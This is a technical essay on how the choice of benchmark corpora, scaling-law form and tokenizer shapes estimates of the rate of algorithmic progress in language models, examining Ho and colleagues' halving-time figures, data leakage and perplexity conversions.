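# How the choice of test text and of models shapes estimates of algorithmic progress in language models

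## What the datasets record and how a rate of progress is computed

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better methods, such as new network designs, better optimisers, or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Most of the datasets used to measure it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text, so the measured progress includes both. The rate matters for forecasts of AI. If the computation needed halves every eight months, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $12.5 million in two years, at unchanged hardware prices.

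Researchers infer this rate from published models. They record each model's size, training data, date and score on a standard text, then fit a trend. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months since 2012. Most of the team worked at MIT or at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper has two versions, an arXiv text of March 2024 and a later text in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and their figures differ enough that it matters which one is quoted.

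### What a model predicts, and how to score it

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a character. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the list of possible tokens. To score a model, a researcher runs it on a test text and records the probability it assigned to the actual next token at each position.

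The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a test text has three tokens, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which here is 10, the same as if the model had given ten tokens equal probability at each step. Lower is better for both. Papers mostly report perplexity, while the equations below use loss. A 10 per cent drop in perplexity is a drop of about 0.105 nats in loss, whatever the starting value.

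N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens of text it learns from. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training run takes. A good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, because training uses about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute in the Ho et al. data lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so this model would be near the bottom of that range.

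### The Ho et al. dataset

Ho and colleagues used scores on three test sets, Penn Treebank and the Wikipedia-based WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. They collected about 410 models from 226 papers published between 2012 and 2023, and included about 231 in the analysis. Nearly all the scores come from the original papers, but the team ran 25 evaluations itself with standard open-source testing software. The reported counts of models with sufficient information do not quite agree (370 in an appendix, about 60 per cent of the collection in the main text), and the team also excluded some models because of their type. The processed data contained 103 transformers, the 2017 network design that underlies most current language models, and 127 models of other designs, mostly recurrent networks.

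A usable row has the perplexity on a test set, the publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training data. The team reconstructed some of these values. Where a paper on a recurrent network gave no parameter count, they calculated one from the number and size of the layers.

The datasets have no column for the quality of a model's training methods, so estimates use the date as a proxy. They therefore count as algorithmic progress anything that makes a later model score better than its N and D would predict.

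D, the entry for training data, can mean either the size of the text or the total number of tokens processed in training, because many models in the collection were trained on the same text repeatedly. A few papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes, or epochs. Ho and colleagues used the size of the text, partly for simplicity and partly because repeated passes bring diminishing returns. For a model trained for 100 epochs, 6ND with this D understates the arithmetic done in training by a factor of 100.

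### From a scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters and training data. Ho and colleagues took theirs from the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced the Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

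Time enters through the idea that a parameter or a token goes further in a later year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes this in a general way, multiplying N by a quality factor q_N and D by a quality factor q_D. Ho and colleagues let both factors grow exponentially with the calendar. With Y for the publication date and Y₀ for a reference year, the law becomes:

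L = E + (A/N^α_param) · e^(−α_year(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) · e^(−β_year(Y−Y₀))

This is a strong assumption. Two models that came out on the same day get the same quality factors, whoever trained them.

The halving time follows in a few steps. Suppose t years pass and the loss is to stay where it was. In the parameter term, the time factor has fallen by e^(−α_year·t), so N can shrink by a factor of e^(−(α_year/α_param)·t) and leave the term unchanged. By the same reasoning D can shrink by e^(−(β_year/β_data)·t). Compute is proportional to N times D, so it shrinks by the product of the two factors, and the rates in the exponents add. Setting that product to one half gives:

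halving time = ln 2 / (α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data)

Ho and colleagues call this quantity the doubling time of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. They also computed it numerically. They first found how far the loss falls when a developer doubles compute and splits it optimally between N and D, and then found how long algorithmic progress takes to produce the same fall. In the NeurIPS text, both methods give a median of 6.1 months.

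They set E to zero in the fit because the data could not determine it, and gave each test set its own A and B while keeping the exponents and yearly rates common to all three. They chose this equation after comparing 15 forms, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero). The comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the equation to every model except one, predicts the loss of the missing model, and repeats this for all of them. A different form did best, with a mean squared error of about 0.042 against about 0.048 for the chosen one, according to the NeurIPS text. They rejected that form because it has two more parameters and produces a separate rate for each test set.

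The uncertainty estimate comes from a bootstrap, which draws a new dataset at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and refits the equation. Repeating this a hundred times gives a hundred halving times, and the headline figure is their median.

### Working the formula

The central coefficients in the NeurIPS text are −0.001 for α_year, 0.083 for α_param, 0.038 for β_year and 0.030 for β_data. They give

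0.693 / (−0.001/0.083 + 0.038/0.030) = 0.693 / (−0.012 + 1.267) ≈ 0.55 years, or 6.6 months.

In the arXiv text the same four coefficients are 0.004, 0.068, 0.036 and 0.040, and the result is

0.693 / (0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040) = 0.693 / (0.059 + 0.900) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

The published median halving times are 6.1 months in the NeurIPS text and 8.4 months in the arXiv text. Rounding might just explain the difference between the arXiv median and the halving time computed from the printed coefficients, since coefficients that round to the printed values can give anything from 8.4 to 9.0 months. For the NeurIPS text the range is 6.4 to 6.9 months, so rounding cannot explain the whole difference. The rest comes from the bootstrap. The median of a hundred halving times need not equal the halving time computed from a single set of central coefficients, especially when the coefficients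 vary together from one refit to the next.

The split of progress between parameters and data is probably best ignored. Taken literally, the parameter coefficient of −0.001 in the NeurIPS fit means that parameters became very slightly less useful each year and that all the progress came from better use of data. But the 90 per cent interval for that coefficient runs from −0.032 to 0.017, and in refits, a larger share of progress from parameters comes with a smaller share from data. A co-author later wrote, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate for compute was much more stable.

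The estimated rate of progress is in effect a ratio of two very small numbers. In the NeurIPS fit, doubling the training data lowers the data term by about 2.1 per cent and a year of progress lowers it by about 3.7 per cent, so a year is worth roughly 1.8 doublings of data. The 90 per cent interval for β_data runs from 0.020 to 0.050. With everything else in the formula unchanged, the halving time is 4.4 months at 0.020 and 11.1 months at 0.050. These figures are only illustrative, since the other coefficients would also shift in a real refit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Anything else that steadily shifts recorded perplexities by a few per cent a year directly changes the estimate.

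### Why the two versions differ

Besides using their preferred equation, Ho and colleagues pooled the halving times from several forms of the equation to show how much the choice of form matters. The table compares these results with those from three variations on the preferred equation. All figures are halving times in months, with the median first.

| Calculation | arXiv text, March 2024 | NeurIPS text |
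|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled across equation forms | 7.8 (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Preferred equation, with E fitted | 8.8 (95%: 4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (90%: 2.4 to 10.8) |
| D as tokens seen, models with unknown epochs dropped | 3.5 (95%: 1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (95%: 0.9 to 22.0) |
| D as tokens seen, unknown epochs set to one | 9.1 (95%: 4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (95%: −7.3 to 20.2) |

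The later interval in the top row, from the NeurIPS version, looks narrower than the earlier one only because it covers 90 per cent of the refits rather than 95. At 95 per cent it runs from 2.6 to 14.8 months, which is wider than the earlier interval. The pooled interval, 1.7 to 22.5 months, is labelled 95 per cent in the NeurIPS results section but 90 per cent in the abstract and an appendix. The 90 is more likely right, because another appendix has a wider interval, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for the same pooled estimate. A plot legend in the NeurIPS version also swaps the two medians, 6.1 and 7.5.

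Ho and colleagues explain the changes in an appendix to the NeurIPS text. They rechecked the data, corrected errors and changed the pooling method. The arXiv text pooled the ten best combinations of equation form and regularisation strength, which could include the same form several times. The later version includes each form once, at its best strength, and so reflects disagreement between forms more fully. The new pooling cannot have affected the preferred equation, so of the stated changes, only the corrected data can explain the drop from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The appendix does not list which entries were wrong.

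The shift is well within the uncertainty that Ho and colleagues had already reported, as they point out, but it is large for a change that came from proofreading. A halving time of T months means an efficiency gain of 2^(12/T) per year, so the preferred equation's estimate rose from 2.7× to 3.9× per year. The halving time in the bottom row of the table changed much more, from 9.1 months to 1.7, and its interval now includes negative values, which would mean that compute requirements rose. The team had concluded in the arXiv text that the definition of training data made little difference, but in the NeurIPS text they call these estimates highly noisy and suspect that assuming one epoch wherever the number of epochs is unknown was a poor choice. A compromise definition, which gives less weight to repeated passes, yields a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how one treats the unknown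 epoch counts.

Both abstracts give the halving time as approximately eight months, although the calculation behind it changed between versions. The earlier arXiv version gives an interval of 5 to 14 months, from the preferred equation, while the NeurIPS version gives 2 to 22 months, from the pooled estimate. Epoch AI's summary page for the paper still quotes the earlier interval.

The later Epoch AI post restates the result as 3× per year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5× to 64×. This is a halving time of 7.6 months, with a range from 2 to about 20 months. According to the same post, Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code that had little effect on the numbers.

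### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

Ho and colleagues compounded their halving time over the years from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a gain of about 22,000×, meaning that better algorithms had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. They started in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier estimated that the physical compute used in training runs doubled roughly every six months over the same period, which Ho and colleagues put at about a million-fold increase. Multiplying the two gains gives a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, with slightly under two-thirds of it, on a logarithmic scale, coming from physical compute.

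The 22,000 matches the pooled median in the NeurIPS text, since nine years at 7.5 months per halving is 14.4 halvings, or a factor of about 21,600. Compounding makes the figure extremely sensitive to the rate:

| Halving time (months) | Where it comes from | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Preferred equation, NeurIPS text | about 210,000× |
| 7.5 | Pooled, NeurIPS text | about 22,000× |
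| 8.4 | Preferred equation, arXiv text | about 7,400× |
| 22.5 | Slow end of the pooled interval | about 28× |

At the fast end of the pooled interval, 1.7 months, the gain would exceed an absurd 10^19, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of such short halving times. The choice of dates affects the gain nearly as much as the rate does. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote the 22,000× figure as the gain between 2012 and 2023, but eleven years at 7.5 months per halving would give about 200,000×.

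Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and give reasons to distrust it. They do not observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data, though they fairly add that one would hardly expect to. Observing such a gain directly would require an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute and a recent model that matched its score with a tiny fraction of it, and early researchers did not have that much compute. The missing observation is therefore only weak evidence against the figure, but without it the figure depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

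Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method that needs no scaling law. They picked a well-known model, found later ones with about the same perplexity, and measured how fast training compute fell. In the NeurIPS text, the models that match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, give a halving time of 11.7 months, and those that match ALiBi, a transformer variant, give 16.6 months. Over nine years, those rates would compound to reductions of about 600× and 90×. Ho and colleagues preferred the fitted equation because each of these trends rests on only a handful of models from a few recent years, and because the result depends heavily on the reference model. In the arXiv text, the halving time was 14.9 months at Megatron-LM's perplexity level, 5.9 at GPT-2's and 6.9 at Gopher's.

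Their other reservation is that, in the equation, a year of progress cuts the compute requirement by the same factor for models of every size, whereas the gains from real innovations vary with scale. Older recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers at small sizes, and the savings from the Chinchilla scaling law grow with the compute budget, from 1.25× at the scale of GPT-2 to 1.6× at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM, according to the NeurIPS text. Ho and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that a developer with every modern technique could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one.

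## Choosing the test text: Penn Treebank and WikiText

Every loss in the Ho et al. data measures how well a model predicts English text from Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. The two WikiText datasets share their test articles, so the whole estimate rests on 60 Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank's sample of newspaper text. Together these contain 328,000 tokens, about the length of three novels.

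### The three corpora

Penn Treebank is by far the oldest, and its makers built it to provide text with the grammar marked up, not to test language models. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes more than 4.5 million words of American English, which annotators labelled by part of speech between 1989 and 1992. Marcus acknowledges in a footnote that the raw text is more of an opportunistic collection than a designed sample of the language. A later overview by Taylor, Marcus and Santorini lists IBM computer manuals, nursing notes, Wall Street Journal articles and telephone conversations among the sources.

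Language modellers use only about a million words of this, all from the Wall Street Journal, in a version that Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. According to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), the preparation put every word in lower case, removed the punctuation and replaced every number with the letter N. It also kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single marker for unknown words. One passage reads "the federal government has had to pump in $ N billion". A model can therefore score well on this text without predicting a specific number, a capital letter or most of the rarer names.

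Merity and colleagues released WikiText in 2016 because of these limitations. They took the 28,595 Wikipedia articles that editors had rated Good or Featured, dropped sections that were mostly lists, and replaced mathematical formulas with a marker. WikiText keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, although its tokenizer splits a number like 8,600 into three tokens. An unknown-word marker replaces words that occur fewer than three times. WikiText-103 contains all the articles, while WikiText-2 has 600 training articles and is about twice the size of Penn Treebank.

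| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of tokens replaced by the unknown-word marker | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Capitals | removed | kept | kept |
| Numbers | replaced by N | kept | kept |

The two WikiText corpora use the same 60 test articles, but a word that appears in the WikiText-103 version may be replaced by an unknown-word marker in the WikiText-2 version. Scores on the two are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same model.

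Ho and colleagues give the typical vocabularies as roughly 10,000, 22,000 and 268,000. The second figure, for WikiText-2, does not match the 33,278 in the corpus's own paper. The discrepancy probably matters little. They used vocabulary size only in a side calculation that added a vocabulary term to the equation, and an error shared by nearly all the WikiText-2 models would mostly change that corpus's constant rather than the yearly rate.

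### Why old texts, and what they cost

Ho and colleagues chose these corpora mainly for continuity. Estimating a trend from 2012 to 2023 requires texts on which researchers tested neural language models throughout that period, and few exist. Papers also commonly reported perplexity on these corpora, so the team could collect hundreds of scores without training any models.

Another advantage of the old corpora is that each comes with its own training text. The Penn Treebank results that Merity and colleagues compiled include a 2012 recurrent network with about 6 million parameters and a perplexity of 124.7. Their own network, four years later, had 21 million parameters and scored 70.9. Both were trained on the same 929,590 tokens, so neither more data nor better data can explain the gain. Perplexity fell by about 13 per cent a year, or 11 per cent starting from a better 2012 network that scored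 113.7. Some of this decline came from the larger network, but the rate is in the same range as the 10 per cent a year that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms.

A drawback of Penn Treebank and WikiText is their narrow subject matter. Financial news and polished encyclopedia articles contain almost no computer code, casual conversation or text in languages other than English, so a method that helps only with these kinds of text will not show up in the trend.

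Penn Treebank's small size also matters, though more for training than for testing. If the negative log probabilities of individual tokens have a standard deviation of around 3 nats, a test of 82,431 tokens gives their average with a standard error of about 0.01 nats, or 1 per cent of perplexity. (This treats tokens as independent, which is a bit optimistic.) But some of the networks trained on Penn Treebank had 66 million parameters, about 70 for every training token, and a network that large can easily memorise its training text. Researchers put a lot of work into preventing this, for instance with variants of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Those were real improvements, but developers of frontier models mostly did not have this problem, because their models trained on each page of a huge web collection about once. Some of the measured progress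 therefore matters much less to them.

The third drawback is that developers of the largest models have had less and less reason to report these scores. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, it skipped the Wikipedia-based tests because their text was in the training data. It reported only Penn Treebank, because that text predates the modern web. WikiText-2 remained common into the mid-2020s in papers on compressing trained models, where researchers score the same model before and after compression. These papers add little to a trend in training efficiency, and Ho and colleagues exclude compressed models anyway. To extend the trend past 2023, researchers therefore have to run the evaluations themselves or switch to another measure, such as private test texts or capability indices.

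### From the benchmark's own training text to the web

Early models in the collection often trained only on the training part of the corpus they were tested on. Later models generally pretrained on much more text, mostly from the web. It isn't obvious whether this change raises or lowers the estimated rate of progress.

If two models have the same number of parameters, and one is trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 100 million tokens of general web text, the Wikipedia model will predict WikiText better because all of its training text resembles the test. The later models are trained on web text, so this effect makes progress look slower than it was. But large web collections often include Wikipedia, which gives models trained on them an extra advantage on WikiText and makes progress look faster.

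Ho and colleagues also expect a few models, such as GPT-2, to have unusually poor WikiText scores because they appeared after large-scale pretraining began but before Wikipedia was commonly included in training data. Their scores can make the fitted trend flatter or steeper, depending on whether most of the other models came before or after these models.

They expect the overall effect to be minor because most of their models were pretrained on a larger collection of text. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with their own classification, in which about 85 per cent of the models were trained on the benchmark's training text and only about 2 per cent were trained on neither its training text nor its test text. Both can be true only if most of that 85 per cent were also trained on a lot of other text.

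The composition of the training data can greatly affect perplexity on WikiText. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment from the 2020 paper on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3 and held the amount of training data fixed. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text cut WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop of 32 per cent, or 0.39 nats in loss. If a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by 10 per cent, this change in data equals 3.7 years of progress. If the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every 6.1 months, those 3.7 years would look like a more than 100-fold saving in compute.

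Suppose the model without Wikipedia had come out in 2019 and the model with it in 2021. Both would have the same N and D in the dataset, so the equation would attribute the whole 0.39 nats to the later date, and therefore to better algorithms.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what one wants to measure. Better training text is a real gain, though not everyone counts it as a better method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay that doubts Epoch AI's exponential trend, puts data-related improvements in their own category. But the Pile result probably overstates even the gain from better data, because the added text included not only good general training material but also text that simply resembled the test. Adding Wikipedia to a training set would presumably help much less on a test of computer code than on a test drawn from Wikipedia.

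Training on the test text itself helps a model most. The WikiText test articles are ordinary Wikipedia pages, so a training set with a full copy of Wikipedia will contain some version of them unless the developer removes them. In the Ho et al. classification, the remaining models, roughly 13 per cent of the total, had trained on both the training text and the test text. These probably tend to be later models with large training sets, so leakage should make progress look faster.

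Ho and colleagues checked this by refitting their equation to the 85 per cent alone. The median halving time was 5.7 months (90 per cent interval 1.7 to 12.6), compared with 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) for the full data. If leakage had inflated the estimated rate of progress, the halving time should have been longer in the refit, but it was slightly shorter. The change is far too small to mean anything, but the check is decent evidence that known leakage does not explain the result. It is weaker evidence about undisclosed leakage, because the classification depends on published accounts of what each model trained on.

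### One rate for three texts

The preferred equation covers all three corpora but gives each its own constants, with WikiText-103 as the baseline. A dummy variable, equal to 1 for Penn Treebank scores and 0 otherwise, adds an offset to the constant in each of the equation's two terms. A second dummy variable does the same for WikiText-2.

The offsets in the parameter term are zero to three decimal places in the NeurIPS fit. The offsets in the data term are 0.190 for Penn Treebank and 0.163 for WikiText-2. These are exponentiated, so they make the data term 21 and 18 per cent larger, respectively. With these offsets, the equation predicts a perplexity of about 107 on WikiText-103, 158 on WikiText-2 and 170 on Penn Treebank for a model with the smallest N and D in the dataset at the reference date.

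The sign of the WikiText-2 offset is surprising. WikiText-2 uses the same test articles as WikiText-103 but replaces more of their rare words with a single marker, which should make the text easier to predict. The offset instead indicates that the text is harder to predict, even though the equation accounts separately for the smaller training set.

A plausible explanation is that the offsets absorb part of the effect of having little data. When a model is trained only on a benchmark's own text, the corpus fixes the amount of training data, D, so the effects of a harder corpus and a smaller training set are hard to separate. WikiText-103 has 49 times as much training text as WikiText-2. If that difference accounted for the whole gap between them in the data term, the data exponent, β_data, would be about 0.07. The same calculation for WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank also gives about 0.07, whereas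 the fitted value is 0.030. With the other coefficients unchanged, an exponent of 0.07 would lengthen the halving time from 6.6 months to about 16.

This is an illustration, not a better estimate, because a real refit would change the other coefficients, 0.07 lies outside the 90 per cent interval for the exponent (0.020 to 0.050), and the intervals for the offsets just include zero. Still, it suggests that the corpus constants could matter a lot for the estimated rate of progress.

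Ho and colleagues' preferred equation, equation 7, also assumes that progress was equally fast on all three texts. Several of their other candidates let the yearly rates of progress differ between texts. The table gives each equation's mean squared error in predicting language models left out of the fit, at its best regularisation strength.

| Equation | What differs by corpus | Coefficients | Error, arXiv text | Error, NeurIPS text |
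|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 6 | 0.0523 | 0.0476 |
| 4 | Yearly rate for parameters | 8 | 0.0511 | 0.0462 |
| 5 | Yearly rate for data | 8 | 0.0500 | 0.0446 |
| 6 | Both yearly rates | 10 | 0.0502 | 0.0452 |
| 7 (preferred) | Both constants | 10 | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 10 | Constants and yearly rates | 14 | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 11 | Constants, yearly rates and exponents | 18 | 0.0510 | 0.0440 |

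Equation 7 was a sensible choice in the arXiv text, where only equation 10 predicted better, and by a trivial margin. After the team corrected the data, every equation in the table with corpus-specific rates did better than equation 7, which came eleventh of 15 candidates. (A plot in the NeurIPS text ranks it fifth, which does not match the printed errors.) The team still kept equation 7 and its regularisation strength, which had been the best of the six they tried on the earlier data but was the worst on the corrected data. Because they kept that strength, the NeurIPS text quotes an error of about 0.048 for equation 7, not the 0.0468 in the table.

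Ho and colleagues give two reasons for preferring equation 7 to equation 10. The first is that equation 7 has two fewer parameters, but by their printed definitions the difference is four. Simplicity can't explain why they preferred equation 7 to equation 5, which has fewer coefficients and a lower error. The second reason, that a single rate is easier to interpret, is fair, but it means the rate depends partly on a choice about presentation.

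None of this is strong evidence that the rates differ. An error of 0.0468 means that the equation typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22 nats, compared with 0.21 for equation 10. Either miss equals about two years of progress, so the difference between the equations is small relative to the noise. Data corrections have also already changed the ranking once. Equations 4 to 6 have no separate constants, so their corpus-specific rates may partly reflect differences in difficulty. The fairest comparison is between equations 7 and 10, which both have the constants.

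Results that Merity and colleagues published when they introduced WikiText give a more direct reason to doubt that one rate fits all three texts. They compared their new model, a recurrent network that can copy a word from the previous 100, with a similar network that could not copy. Copying lowered perplexity from 80.6 to 70.9 on Penn Treebank, or 12 per cent, and from 100.9 to 80.8 on WikiText-2, or 20 per cent. If perplexity falls by 10 per cent a year, those gains equal about 1.2 years of progress on Penn Treebank and 2.1 years on WikiText-2. Copying helps most with rare words, and the preparation of Penn Treebank removed most of those. Ho and colleagues exclude cache models, which work on a similar principle, so this result may not be in their fit, but the gains from other methods could easily differ between texts in the same way.

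The NeurIPS paper does not report the three rates from equation 10, or the corpus-specific rates from any other equation. The team released its code and data, so anyone can refit the equation to get the separate rates. Until someone publishes them, readers can't tell whether the halving time of about eight months holds for each of the three texts or is an average of fast progress on one and slow progress on another.

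## Comparing perplexity across tokenizers

Even on the same test text, perplexities per token are comparable only if the models split the text into the same tokens. Language models of the early 2010s mostly predicted whole words. Most later ones predict sub-words, pieces of words such as "token" and "izer", so they make more predictions on the same text. These predictions are easier on average, since "izer" is not hard to guess after "token". Perplexity averages over predictions, so a model can have a lower perplexity just because it makes more and easier ones. Researchers moved from words to sub-words during the years that Ho and colleagues studied, and this change will look like algorithmic progress in any dataset that isn't adjusted for it.

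### From loss per token to loss per word

The solution is to go back to the total loss. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gave to successive tokens yields the probability it gave to the whole text, and the sum of the negative logarithms is the negative logarithm of that product. The total therefore measures how well the model predicted the text, however many steps it took. Dividing by the number of words, which belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer, gives a comparable average. With T tokens and W words:

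loss per word = total loss / W = (total loss / T) × (T / W) = loss per token × tokens per word

Taking exponentials, word perplexity is token perplexity raised to the power T/W.

Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words, which take up 6,000 bytes.

| | Word-level model | Sub-word model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Token perplexity | 30.0 | 14.9 |
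| Total loss | 3,400 | 3,510 |
| Loss per word | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Word perplexity | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The sub-word model's token perplexity is half that of its rival, yet it is the worse model.

Such reversals also happen with real models. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy scored recent open models on WikiText-2 and converted every score to the token count of Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, which works like converting to words. Before conversion, Qwen 2.5 1.5B looked better than Llama 3.2 1B, with a perplexity of 9.80 against 10.20. But its tokenizer produces 3.5 per cent more tokens, and its converted perplexity was 10.63. The largest correction was for Mixtral 8x7B, whose tokenizer produces 13.8 per cent more tokens than Llama 3's. Its perplexity rose 21.6 per cent, from 4.10 to 4.99, which is nearly two years of progress at the Ho et al. rate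 of about 10 per cent a year.

The corrections are this large because converting token perplexity to word perplexity means raising it to the power of the ratio of tokens to words. The table shows the word perplexity that corresponds to a token perplexity of 20 at several real ratios.

| Tokenizer | Text | Tokens per word | Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-words learned from WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 test | 1.06 | 24 |
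| Megatron-LM | WikiText-103 test | 1.10 | 27 |
| Llama 3 | WikiText-2 test | 1.18 | 34 |
| Mixtral | WikiText-2 test | 1.34 | 55 |
| Llama 2 | PG19 (books) | 1.70 | 162 |

The first ratio comes from token counts in *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020), the second from *Megatron-LM* (2019), and the next two from dividing Taylor and McCoy's counts by WikiText's 245,569 tokens. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) also gives a ratio of about 1.1, for GPT-2's tokenizer on web text. The Llama 2 ratio, from *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025), is so high partly because that paper counts each stretch of text between spaces as one word, including any attached comma, whereas WikiText counts the comma as a separate word.

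The correction from token perplexity to word perplexity grows with perplexity, so each score needs its own conversion. At 1.10 tokens per word, a token perplexity of 10 rises by 26 per cent and one of 40 rises by 45 per cent. Whoever builds the dataset must first check whether the paper has already converted its scores. The Megatron-LM paper reports word-level perplexity, dividing the loss summed over 270,329 sub-words by the 245,566 words in the original text. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* also reports word-level perplexity for a model that predicts sub-words. Converting such scores again would be as bad as never converting token-level ones. For example, a correct word perplexity of 22.6 would become 31.

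### Bits per byte

Bytes avoid the question of what counts as a word. A byte is a basic unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. If the text has B bytes,

bits per byte = (T / B) × loss per token / ln 2

where dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models that read raw bytes with models that read sub-words. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, prefer the measure for the same reason: the number of bytes is the same for every tokenizer, while token perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

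The halving time is almost the same whether losses are measured per word or per byte. On a given corpus, the two losses differ by a constant factor. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation sets the irreducible loss E to zero, so multiplying every loss on a corpus by a constant changes only that corpus's A and B. The exponents and yearly rates, which determine the halving time, stay the same, apart from small effects of the regularisation penalty and each corpus's weight in the fit. Mixing units within a corpus does cause problems, particularly if one unit becomes more common over time.

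Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though many papers say it is. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Its loss is log V per token, so its bits per byte are the number of tokens per byte times log₂ V. As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises, but they don't cancel. On English web text, the model scores 8 bits per byte with a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, 3.24 with about 24,000 tokens and 3.93 with about a million. The larger vocabularies give lower scores than single bytes, without any training of the model, because their makers built them from real text and gave common strings their own tokens.

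Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that no measure can have all three of the properties one would want:

- only the true probabilities of the text get the best expected score
- two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score
- untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers

Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. The third seems the right one to give up when measuring algorithmic progress, because a tokenizer is part of the method. If a better tokenizer lets developers reach the same bits per byte with less compute, that is real progress. A measure that lacked the second property would be much worse, since it could show progress when predictions had not changed.

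One proposed alternative has this problem. It takes a model's loss per token and subtracts the loss of a model that predicts tokens only from how often each one occurs. Tao and colleagues supported it in 2024 by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of that correlation came from pooling small and large models, and that it dropped to 0.057 once they removed the effect of model size. On the same data, the measure and bits per character favoured different vocabularies at every model size.

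Even after conversion to bits per byte, a lower loss that comes from the tokenizer alone is weak evidence of a more capable model. Schaeffer and Koyejo took models that shared the same 24-layer design and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers, and compared their bits per byte with their scores on each of four benchmarks. If fewer bits meant a better model, the correlations would be strongly negative, but they ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a set of mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues expect differences in perplexity to broadly reflect differences in capability, which may well be true when models differ greatly in scale and method.

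Bits per byte also has a weakness when used to compare languages, which *Apples to Apples?* (2026) attributes to differences in character encoding between scripts. Penn Treebank and WikiText are in English, so this hardly matters here.

### What conversion leaves unsolved

Converting perplexities to a common unit corrects for differences in token count, but not for differences in the text being predicted. The unknown-word markers in the older corpora can create such differences. A University of Washington lecture gives the example of a sentence about the Milky Way in which a marker replaces "Milky". A word-level model has to predict only that some rare word comes next, while a sub-word model that reads the original sentence has to predict "Milky" itself.

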